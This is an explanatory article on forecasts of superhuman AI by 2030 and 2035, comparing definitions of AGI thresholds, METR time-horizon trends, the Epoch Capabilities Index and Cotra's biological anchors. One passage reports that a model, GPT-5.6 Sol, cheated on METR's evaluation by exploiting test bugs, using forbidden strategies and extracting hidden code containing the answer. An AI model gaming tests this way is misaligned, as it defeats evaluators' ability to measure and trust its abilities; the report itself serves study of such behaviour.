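# Forecasts of superhuman AI by 2030 and 2035: the evidence behind them and the record of earlier predictions

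## What the forecasts for 2030 and 2035 claim

Forecasts of superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) give a year, or probabilities for a range of years, for when machines will outperform people at a stated set of tasks. One such forecast is that AI will surpass the best human experts at every non-robotic task by about 2030 and at all tasks by about 2035. Non-robotic tasks are those a person can do entirely through a computer, such as writing software or drafting a contract. The 2035 forecast adds tasks that require a machine to act physically, such as surgery, repair or cooking. Both levels of ability are often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI at or above human level across most tasks. The term is uninformative without a definition, because one person may use it to mean AI that matches a competent office worker and another to mean AI that matches the best surgeon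 in the world.

Public forecasts usually give one half of this pair, or the order of the two halves without dates for both. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, comes close to the first half. He expects AI systems "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, and thinks 2027 plausible. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports a talk in Toronto in November 2026 by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the foundation's board. He said that in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. That would also be 2030, but he was describing a possibility, and the article's account of his remark includes no odds.

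Other forecasts explicitly separate digital from physical work. The Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* covers Elon Musk's prediction of August 2026, which excludes any work that involves "shaping atoms". Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher giving a personal view, also expects broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027. He thinks automation of physical jobs could lag because robots are scarce and take time to build, according to People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a Davos interview reported by The Express Tribune that AI would first become better than almost all humans at almost everything, and "eventually" better than all humans at everything, "even robotics".

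Some statements that mention 2030 are too vague to compare with these forecasts. According to Fortune, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a German newspaper in late 2025 that he would be very surprised if there were no extraordinarily capable models by 2030 that do things people cannot do. For decades, chess programs have done things people cannot do, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

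### What the date is a date for

Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI forecasts in his newsletter thezvi, lists several events that people may mean by AI "timelines", including the creation of a system with particular abilities, the first effects in the physical world, the point when AI has taken over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart. Even for forecasts about abilities alone, the date depends on which humans the AI must outperform, on how much of their work, and at what price.

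Scott Alexander's forecasts show that the date depends on which humans AI is compared with. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He then gives even odds that the "superhuman gap", the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, will be less than four years. Adding the two medians, which is only approximate, puts this smarter AI around 2038, well after the 2030 of the two-part claim. He argues for a short gap because AI went from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many domains, and the remaining distance is smaller. Against this, he points out that there is less training data at the top of the human range. AI skills are also uneven, so a system might do most of a job very well but fail at a part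 that a genius handles easily.

Forecast dates also depend on whether AI must outperform humans at every task or only at most of them. If it must do so at every task, the date depends on the hardest one, whereas a threshold of 90% lets a forecaster ignore the hardest tenth. In surveys, AI researchers put machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 2047, and machines that could do every occupation at 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the RAND research organisation. But an occupation is only a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects, so the second date should not be 69 years after the first. Respondents may have imagined a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep however good the machines became, or they may not have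 thought hard about the question.

Including price in a threshold can make it harder or easier to meet. A system that outperforms lawyers but costs fifty times as much would displace few of them. 80,000 Hours paraphrases the survey's condition as better *or* more cheaply, rather than both, and a cheap, mediocre machine would satisfy that version.

### Capability and deployment

The two-part claim is about capability, or what AI can do. Deployment is how widely people use it, and Sarma and colleagues treat the transformation of society as a further stage after that. The 2035 half of the claim would therefore be true if a single machine in a laboratory outdid every surgeon, mechanic and cook. Replacing those workers would take very large numbers of such machines, and Lin is referring to a shortage of them.

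Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. In Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that this gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable to being present in most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster. A capable enough AI might also do the work of the IT department that a company would otherwise have to hire before adopting it. His main reason for expecting a longer gap is regulation. His median for the diffusion gap is longer than his median for the superhuman gap, so he mostly expects AI to surpass the top geniuses before ordinary human-level AI has finished spreading.

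Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, puts more weight on the delay between AI gaining an ability and companies using it. In a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that no milestone companies could reach in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The evidence so far is hard to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a test OpenAI built from realistic job tasks, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Companies may have been slow to use an ability that already existed. Epoch AI mostly attributes this to the test's limits, since it does not capture everything a job demands. If so, the model did not fully have the ability.

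### The main definitions side by side

Most of the forecast dates in circulation are for one of eight thresholds. Two of these, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour, come from surveys of published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. A third comes from an expert panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Two more come from questions about AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts.

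The last three terms come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

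| Threshold | What has to be true | Human yardstick | Robot needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply | Human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply | Human workers | Yes |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | A commercially available system wins on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | No |
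| "Weakly general" AI, Metaculus | A system meets a set of easier conditions, none of them robotic | Set by each condition | No |
| General AI, Metaculus | A system meets four conditions, one of them general robotic ability | Set by each condition | Yes |
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The company's own engineers | No |
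| SAR | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a human team without AI | The best human researchers in the world | No |
| TED-AI | AI is at least as good at virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | No |

TED-AI is the closest match for the 2030 half of the claim and HLMI for the 2035 half, but neither is exact. TED-AI's "virtually all" is weaker than "every", and HLMI compares machines with human workers in general and adds a condition on price.

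Several of these definitions are less clear-cut than a table suggests. Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI as better than top experts at virtually all tasks, without the word "cognitive", so a reader who saw only that version might think it included robots. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute replaces the 90th-percentile professional with "top human performance", which is much harder to beat. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, but the survey's definition concerns what machines *could* carry out, so it belongs with the definitions based on capability.

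80,000 Hours calls Metaculus's harder question too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind, and a system could transform office work without it. The question is also too lax. It doesn't require long projects or original scientific insight, so a system might pass while being unable to do most remote jobs.

Unlike the other thresholds, the automated coder and the SAR depend on which of two staffing arrangements a company would prefer. That preference reflects speed and price as well as skill, and a company might prefer its AI to its engineers even if the engineers could still add something useful to the AI's work. Both thresholds concern work inside AI companies. They matter to the wider claim because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which speed it up further. Patel's 2030 date relies on this step because he expects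 AI to match the best human AI researchers first, and other fields to follow soon after.

### Medians, most likely years and conditions

A forecaster who gives a single year has usually summarized a probability distribution, and there is more than one way to do that. Here is an invented distribution for the non-robotic threshold.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
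|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 14% | 14% |
| 2029–30 | 20% | 34% |
| 2031–32 | 13% | 47% |
| 2033–34 | 10% | 57% |
| 2035–36 | 8% | 65% |
| 2037–38 | 6% | 71% |
| 2039–40 | 5% | 76% |
| After 2040, or never | 24% | |

The most likely period is 2029–30, since no other two-year stretch has a higher chance. The median forecast, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, falls in 2033–34. Someone with these beliefs could truthfully call 2030 or so the most likely date while giving odds of about two to one that 2030 will end without the event. The two numbers come apart because the spread is lopsided: the event cannot arrive in the past, but it can slip for decades. (An average date does not exist at all if "never" has any weight.)

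In some published forecasts, the most likely year is earlier than the median. At publication, all the model-based forecasts in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) had 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder, with medians from 2028 to 2033. Alexander's most likely scenario in Astral Codex Ten has AGI in 2031, three years before his median. He puts a quarter of his probability on 2027 or earlier and another quarter after 2045.

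For a group of forecasters, "median" also means the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 2050 for its experts is a median in both senses, because it is the middle value among the experts' individual 50% years.

Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning that their dates hold only if a stated condition is met. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. To see how much that could matter, suppose the invented spread rests on the same assumption and the forecaster thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. If one happens, she puts the chance of reaching the threshold at 5% by the end of 2030, 20% by the end of 2034 and 30% by the end of 2036. Her overall chance for 2030 is then 0.7 × 34% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 25%, down from 34%. Without any change in her view of the technology, her median moves from 2033–34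 to 2035–36.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 has a different kind of condition. It applies only if most of the panel agrees at some point before 2100 that AGI exists, which the institute's experts gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that by the 50% chance implied by the median gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts put the conditional chance by 2065 at 75%, which gives about 60% by the same calculation, so an unconditional median would fall between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians of two questions do not multiply exactly.

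Giving a probability for a fixed deadline avoids some of these problems. In November 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil debated whether AI rapidly improving AI would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the probability above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Comparing only "2040" with "2027" would make the two men seem further apart than they are.

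### Current dates from 2027 to 2050

Different definitions explain only part of the spread in the dates below. HLMI is harder to reach than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI on nearly every count, since it covers physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 predicted a slightly earlier year for HLMI than the institute's experts, surveyed in 2026, predicted for AGI. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about when AGI will come.

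| Date | Threshold | Forecaster and date of forecast | What the date means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | SAR | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | "Likely", without a deliberate slowdown |
| End of 2027 | Superhuman at anything digital | Elon Musk, August 2026 | Flat prediction |
| 2030 | As good as the best experts in every field | Patel, November 2026 | Expected by this year, perhaps earlier |
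| 2033 | General AI, robotics included | Metaculus users, February 2026 | 50% chance |
| 2034 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Scott Alexander, June 2026 | 50% chance |
| 2040 | Full automation | Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Median |
| 2047 | HLMI | Published AI researchers, 2023 | Median |
| 2050 | AGI, non-physical work only | Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Median, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |

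## Extrapolating test scores and task lengths

The simplest way to put a date on superhuman AI is to measure how capable AI is now and how quickly it has improved, then continue the line until it crosses a human level. Most people who do this begin with measurements by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. (The AI itself may need much less time than that.)

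### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks of very different lengths, almost all in software. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* describes the three sets used in the original study of March 2025. One consists of single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. HCAST has 189 tasks in machine learning, cybersecurity and software engineering, and RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in research engineering. The time a person needs for each task puts all three sets on a common scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed this range because no existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 (2019) and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025).

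Skilled people then attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. If it has no successful attempt for a task, it uses an estimate. AI models attempt the same tasks and a program scores their work, which gives each model a success rate on each task.

METR then plots each model's success rates against the logarithm of the human times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

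success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply a b of about 0.6, which gives a success rate of 74% on two-hour tasks and 22% on 100-hour tasks. At 99% success, the same curve gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. That is implausibly short, since Live Science reported that models from early 2025 already completed nearly all tasks of under four minutes. The fit is therefore informative about middling success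 rates but close to useless for estimating the near-perfect reliability that a company would want from unsupervised work.

### The series and its doubling times

Most of the estimates in the table below come from METR (2026) and are based on an enlarged set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The figure for GPT-2 comes from Second Thoughts, and those for GPT-3.5 and o1 come from Timothy B. Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The estimate and interval for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR has also corrected a modelling error, so values for the same model can differ slightly between editions.

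| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
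| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends mostly on the start date of the data. METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate but none for the 89-day estimate, which covers the shortest period.

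The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On METR's older, smaller set, the last two doubling times were 165 and 109 days. The new set made the line steeper by cutting the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR had no rigid rule for selecting the added tasks and thinks they probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

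Results up to February 2026 fit the faster rates better. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, it would have been a little over three hours when Opus 4.6 came out, and even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above that. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, publicly predicted the best horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, and she had adjusted her median upward from there. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached half her median, and by early March Cotra considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

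*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It finds that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A modest improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. The leading models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so doubling times that include 2023 and 2024 probably overstate how quickly AI was improving in those years.

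But this can't explain the growth since early 2025, because all of it happened above the easy range. Going from one hour to 12 took a little under a year and is 3.6 doublings, so the doubling time was just over three months. That figure depends heavily on one noisy estimate, since the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 would give doubling times of about two and five months.

Errors in the human task times seem to affect the time horizons more than their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error were constant, it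 would shift a forecast by only about 1.2 doublings, or roughly five months at a four-month doubling time. A bias that grew with task length would be worse, because it would make the doubling time itself wrong. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the longest tasks would look shorter than they really are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle whether there is such a bias.

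METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article puts the doubling time on METR's earlier plot at four months, close to the 131-day estimate.

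### From 12 hours to a working year

Forecasters typically extrapolate to the date when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of about 167, which takes 7.4 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that takes 657 days, so a count starting in February 2026 ends in late 2027. Starting from the 80% horizon of 70 minutes, the factor is about 1,700, which takes 10.7 doublings.

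| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 7 months | Mid-2030 | Spring 2032 |

The doubling time matters most, moving the 50% date by about two and a half years. The uncertainty in the starting value matters less. With a four-month doubling time, starting from 66 hours gives autumn 2027 and starting from 5.3 hours gives the end of 2028. A later model brings the 80% dates forward by several months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026, nine doublings short of 2,000 hours.

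All of these dates assume that the doubling time stays the same for seven to eleven more doublings. It could get shorter if AI speeds up AI research, or longer if computing power becomes scarce, and extending a straight line can't show which will happen. The AI Futures Project also uses time horizons, but inside a larger model that lets the rate change. The dates also assume that the relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI holds for tasks a hundred times longer than those METR has used most. Fithian's flat stretch shows that relation failing for short tasks, where the data are much better.

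The target of 2,000 hours is also rather arbitrary. Second Thoughts suggests that most jobs need little planning beyond a month. If one month of work is enough, the target is 3.6 doublings closer, which moves the dates earlier by a little over a year at the four-month rate. But METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster. Measuring the target in a specialist's time could therefore add 3.3 doublings, which would roughly cancel the gain from the shorter target.

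METR's tasks are also nearly all software tasks, and progress elsewhere may not be as fast. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found broadly similar doubling rates in nine benchmark domains. If that holds generally, a field in which AI is far behind would still catch up fairly soon. A horizon 100 times shorter than the one for software is about 6.6 doublings behind, or a bit over two years at the four-month rate. Second Thoughts is less confident that the rates will match, and compares AI skills to manufactured goods such as solar panels and wind turbines, which both get cheaper as production grows, but at different rates. A field with a doubling time of a year would end up many years behind software even if the two started level. These comparisons do not cover work that needs a robot.

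### The Epoch Capabilities Index and exhausted benchmarks

Another way to draw a trend is to combine each AI model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The further a model's capability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests, so the index can continue after models have mastered the older benchmarks.

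Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, as of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the index, at 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

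Naam describes a rule of thumb for converting index points into task lengths. Among the models METR has measured, a rise of about five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at OpenAI's 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. The first figure matches METR's 131 days partly because the rule comes from METR's own data. The conversion is still useful because the index covers models too strong for METR's older tasks, and its rise suggests that progress continued beyond the range those tasks could measure. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours has used a similar conversion from Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam accepts that such figures may be right for benchmarks, but denies that they describe real work.

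Margondai and colleagues find that AI has generally taken one to two years to go from well below an expert baseline on a benchmark to matching or beating it. When researchers built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues report that models passed the experts within about a year. On SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, the best score rose by 67 percentage points in a year.

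Some of those gains come from weak tests or from models memorizing solutions in their training data, rather than from greater ability. Margondai and colleagues cite estimates that these two problems inflated SWE-bench scores severalfold. Results on the International Mathematical Olympiad are stronger evidence of ability because its problems are new each year. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, reaching the silver-medal standard, but they needed days of computing and experts had to translate the problems into formal language first. A year later, its Gemini Deep Think scored 35, an officially certified gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language within the human time limit.

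Rapid gains on hard benchmarks are good evidence that AI is improving fast, but weak evidence about how far it has left to go. Once models score close to 100%, a benchmark no longer measures the differences between them, and forecasters have to continue the trend on a harder one whose difficulty nobody knew in advance. High scores have also misled people before. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models beat humans on a reading comprehension test while remaining useless for most tasks.

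### A capability scale with human levels

An index of AI scores can't be used to predict when AI will pass the best experts without an estimate of where those experts would fall on it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to do this, according to gentic.news' *AI Now Surpasses Human Experts in Technical Domains, Study Finds* (2026). The lab collected human benchmark scores, from crowd workers up to domain experts with doctorates and top performers, and placed them on the scale that underlies the ECI.

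On this scale, the best AI passed the average human in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the domain expert in 2025. If the trend continues, it would reach the top-performer level in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. This is among the most direct attempts to estimate when the 2030 half of the two-part claim would come true.

However, the projection covers technical and scientific benchmarks because those had the best human data, and even that data was sparse and inconsistently collected. The method also assumes that what is hard for people is hard for AI. Some benchmarks deliberately break this assumption with puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI, so the lab ran its analysis with and without them. The ten-month interval makes sense only if the trend continues in a straight line. It doesn't account for the chance that the trend changes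 or that benchmark skill fails to carry over to work, and the researchers themselves advise treating the date with skepticism.

Comparisons with human scores also depend on what the humans could use. In a Microsoft study that Margondai and colleagues describe, an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of difficult published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists, and they could not use search engines or consult colleagues. Comparing the system with the best specialist for each case, working normally, would be a much better test of whether it is "better than the best experts".

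### From long tasks to better-than-expert work

METR has very few tasks at the lengths where the leading models now fail. The Time Horizon 1.1 set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. To find where a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs enough tasks on both sides of that point. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had almost no tasks left to show where the model's ability ended. In its February 2026 progress report, METR called the set nearly saturated. METR's staff have said bluntly that the estimates are noisy, and Timothy Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

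The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate also matters more as horizons lengthen. Margondai and colleagues put the 80% horizon at roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth. If horizons double every four months, a tenfold gap means the 80% horizon reaches any given length a little over a year after the 50% horizon. Experts sometimes fail too, and a model that fails half the time can still be valuable if someone can easily check its work and run it again. But checking a year-long project could itself be a large job.

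Cheating has made some recent measurements unreliable. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and used forbidden strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert reports three possible time horizons for the model: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of them a robust measurement. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, so if horizons double every four months, the choice of how to score cheating can shift an extrapolated date by about a year and a half.

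Even a perfect measurement would cover only tasks that METR could score by program. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real ones: its tasks involve nobody else, resources are rarely tight and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. To check how much this matters, METR rated its tasks for "messiness" and found similar trends for tidier and messier ones. But the longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas METR would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15, so the check doesn't cover work that messy. Witkin also objects that METR's human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark. That goes too far, because models from 2023 and 2026 differ enormously on the same tasks, but his criticisms are a fair objection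 to reading the vertical axis as a measure of which jobs AI can do.

METR's November 2026 update tests work that needs more judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Two ratings a year apart on a rough scale are too few to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed only 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, which also suggests that benchmark horizons overstate performance on real work.

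Uneven skills also complicate forecasts about every task. GPT-6 Astra has a record score of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI, but it scores 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between its two scores equals only about five months of progress at the current rate. But mathematics and software both have plenty of checkable answers, and the gap between either of them and a skill like judging which research project deserves funding could be much larger. A single index averages over these differences, so it can hide the weakest skill, on which the two-part claim depends.

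### From expert to best in the world

Even if AI becomes as good as an ordinary expert in most fields, it must still surpass the best expert to meet the 2030 claim. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that this last step would be short, because AI in chess and Go went from first beating professionals to beating every human in only a few years. But the gap was much longer in chess than in Go. Go took less than two years, from DeepMind's AlphaGo beating the professional Fan Hui in October 2015 to its defeat of Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. Chess took nearly nine years, from Deep Thought's win over the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a 1988 tournament game to Deep Blue's match victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Alexander's forecast covers both gaps, with a 25% chance that going from AGI to AI beyond the top geniuses takes less than a year and a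 75% chance that it takes less than ten.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale offers some support for a short gap, but not for Alexander's premise that little distance remains. On it, AI took a little over a year to go from average human to skilled generalist, and another one to two years to reach domain expert. The lab projects that going from domain expert to top performer will take roughly two to three years. At least on technical benchmarks, the top of the human range looks wide, but AI would cross it fairly soon because it is improving quickly.

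Board games are also unusually favourable to machines. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn from who won, so it doesn't need examples of play better than any human's. Mathematics and coding share much of this advantage, because a computer can often check a proof or run a program. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) has driven much of the recent progress in both. The argument from chess and Go is strong for those two fields, but much weaker for choosing a research direction or negotiating a contract, where feedback is slow and people disagree about what a good result looks like. In that kind of work, the shortage of training data that Alexander concedes could slow AI down.

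Even if AI goes quickly from matching ordinary experts to surpassing the best people in each field, surpassing them in all fields could take much longer, because AI may reach expert level in some fields years after others. Suppose the step takes three years in every field, and AI reaches ordinary expert level in the easiest fields, including mathematics, in 2025 and in the hardest in 2032. It would then surpass the best mathematicians in 2028, but the best people in the hardest fields only in 2035. With the same three-year gap, surpassing the best people at every non-robotic task by 2030 would require AI to reach expert level in the slowest field by 2027. The slowest fields are likely to be the ones where METR has not been able to establish a trend.

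## Models based on computing power and automated research

Test results show how fast AI has been improving, but they give little reason to think the pace will last. Another group of forecasts starts from the causes of progress: how much computing power companies can buy, how efficiently their software uses it, and how much research people and AI systems do. A model of these causes can predict that progress will speed up or slow down, but the forecaster has to estimate several quantities that nobody has measured.

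### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. It is usually called the biological anchors report because it uses the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. Cotra then projected how much computation a well-funded project could afford each year. The forecast date is the year when that amount reaches the estimated requirement.

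Cotra's central estimate was that a brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second. Over a billion seconds, or roughly the first 30 years of life, that comes to 10^24 operations, which she used as a low anchor for the training requirement. A very high anchor, about 10^41 operations, counts all the computation that nervous systems performed in the course of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Those estimates depend on how much training the network needs, and especially on how long it must act before it receives feedback.

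How much computation developers can afford depends on its price, their spending and algorithmic progress, meaning software improvements that achieve the same result with less computation. Forecasters often combine hardware and software into "effective compute", which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years and algorithmic progress to halve the amount required every two to three years. She assumed spending would grow until the largest project cost about 1% of the largest national economy. Her median forecast was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

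Such a date is sensitive to the assumed growth rate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the requirement in 2020 was 10^12 times the compute anyone could afford. If affordable effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the gap closes in about 30 years, in 2050. If it grows 6.3-fold a year, the gap closes in about 15 years, in 2035. A forecaster could therefore estimate the requirement correctly from the brain and still be 15 years out by misjudging the growth rate.

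Cotra shortened her forecast long before the recent jump in AI abilities. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had adopted a lower threshold, AI that could automate AI research, because she thought the remaining advances would follow from it. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would suffice, and deep learning had continued to improve with scale. In a discussion in late 2023, her median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, around 2036. By November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she was saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, while calling for much more and better data.

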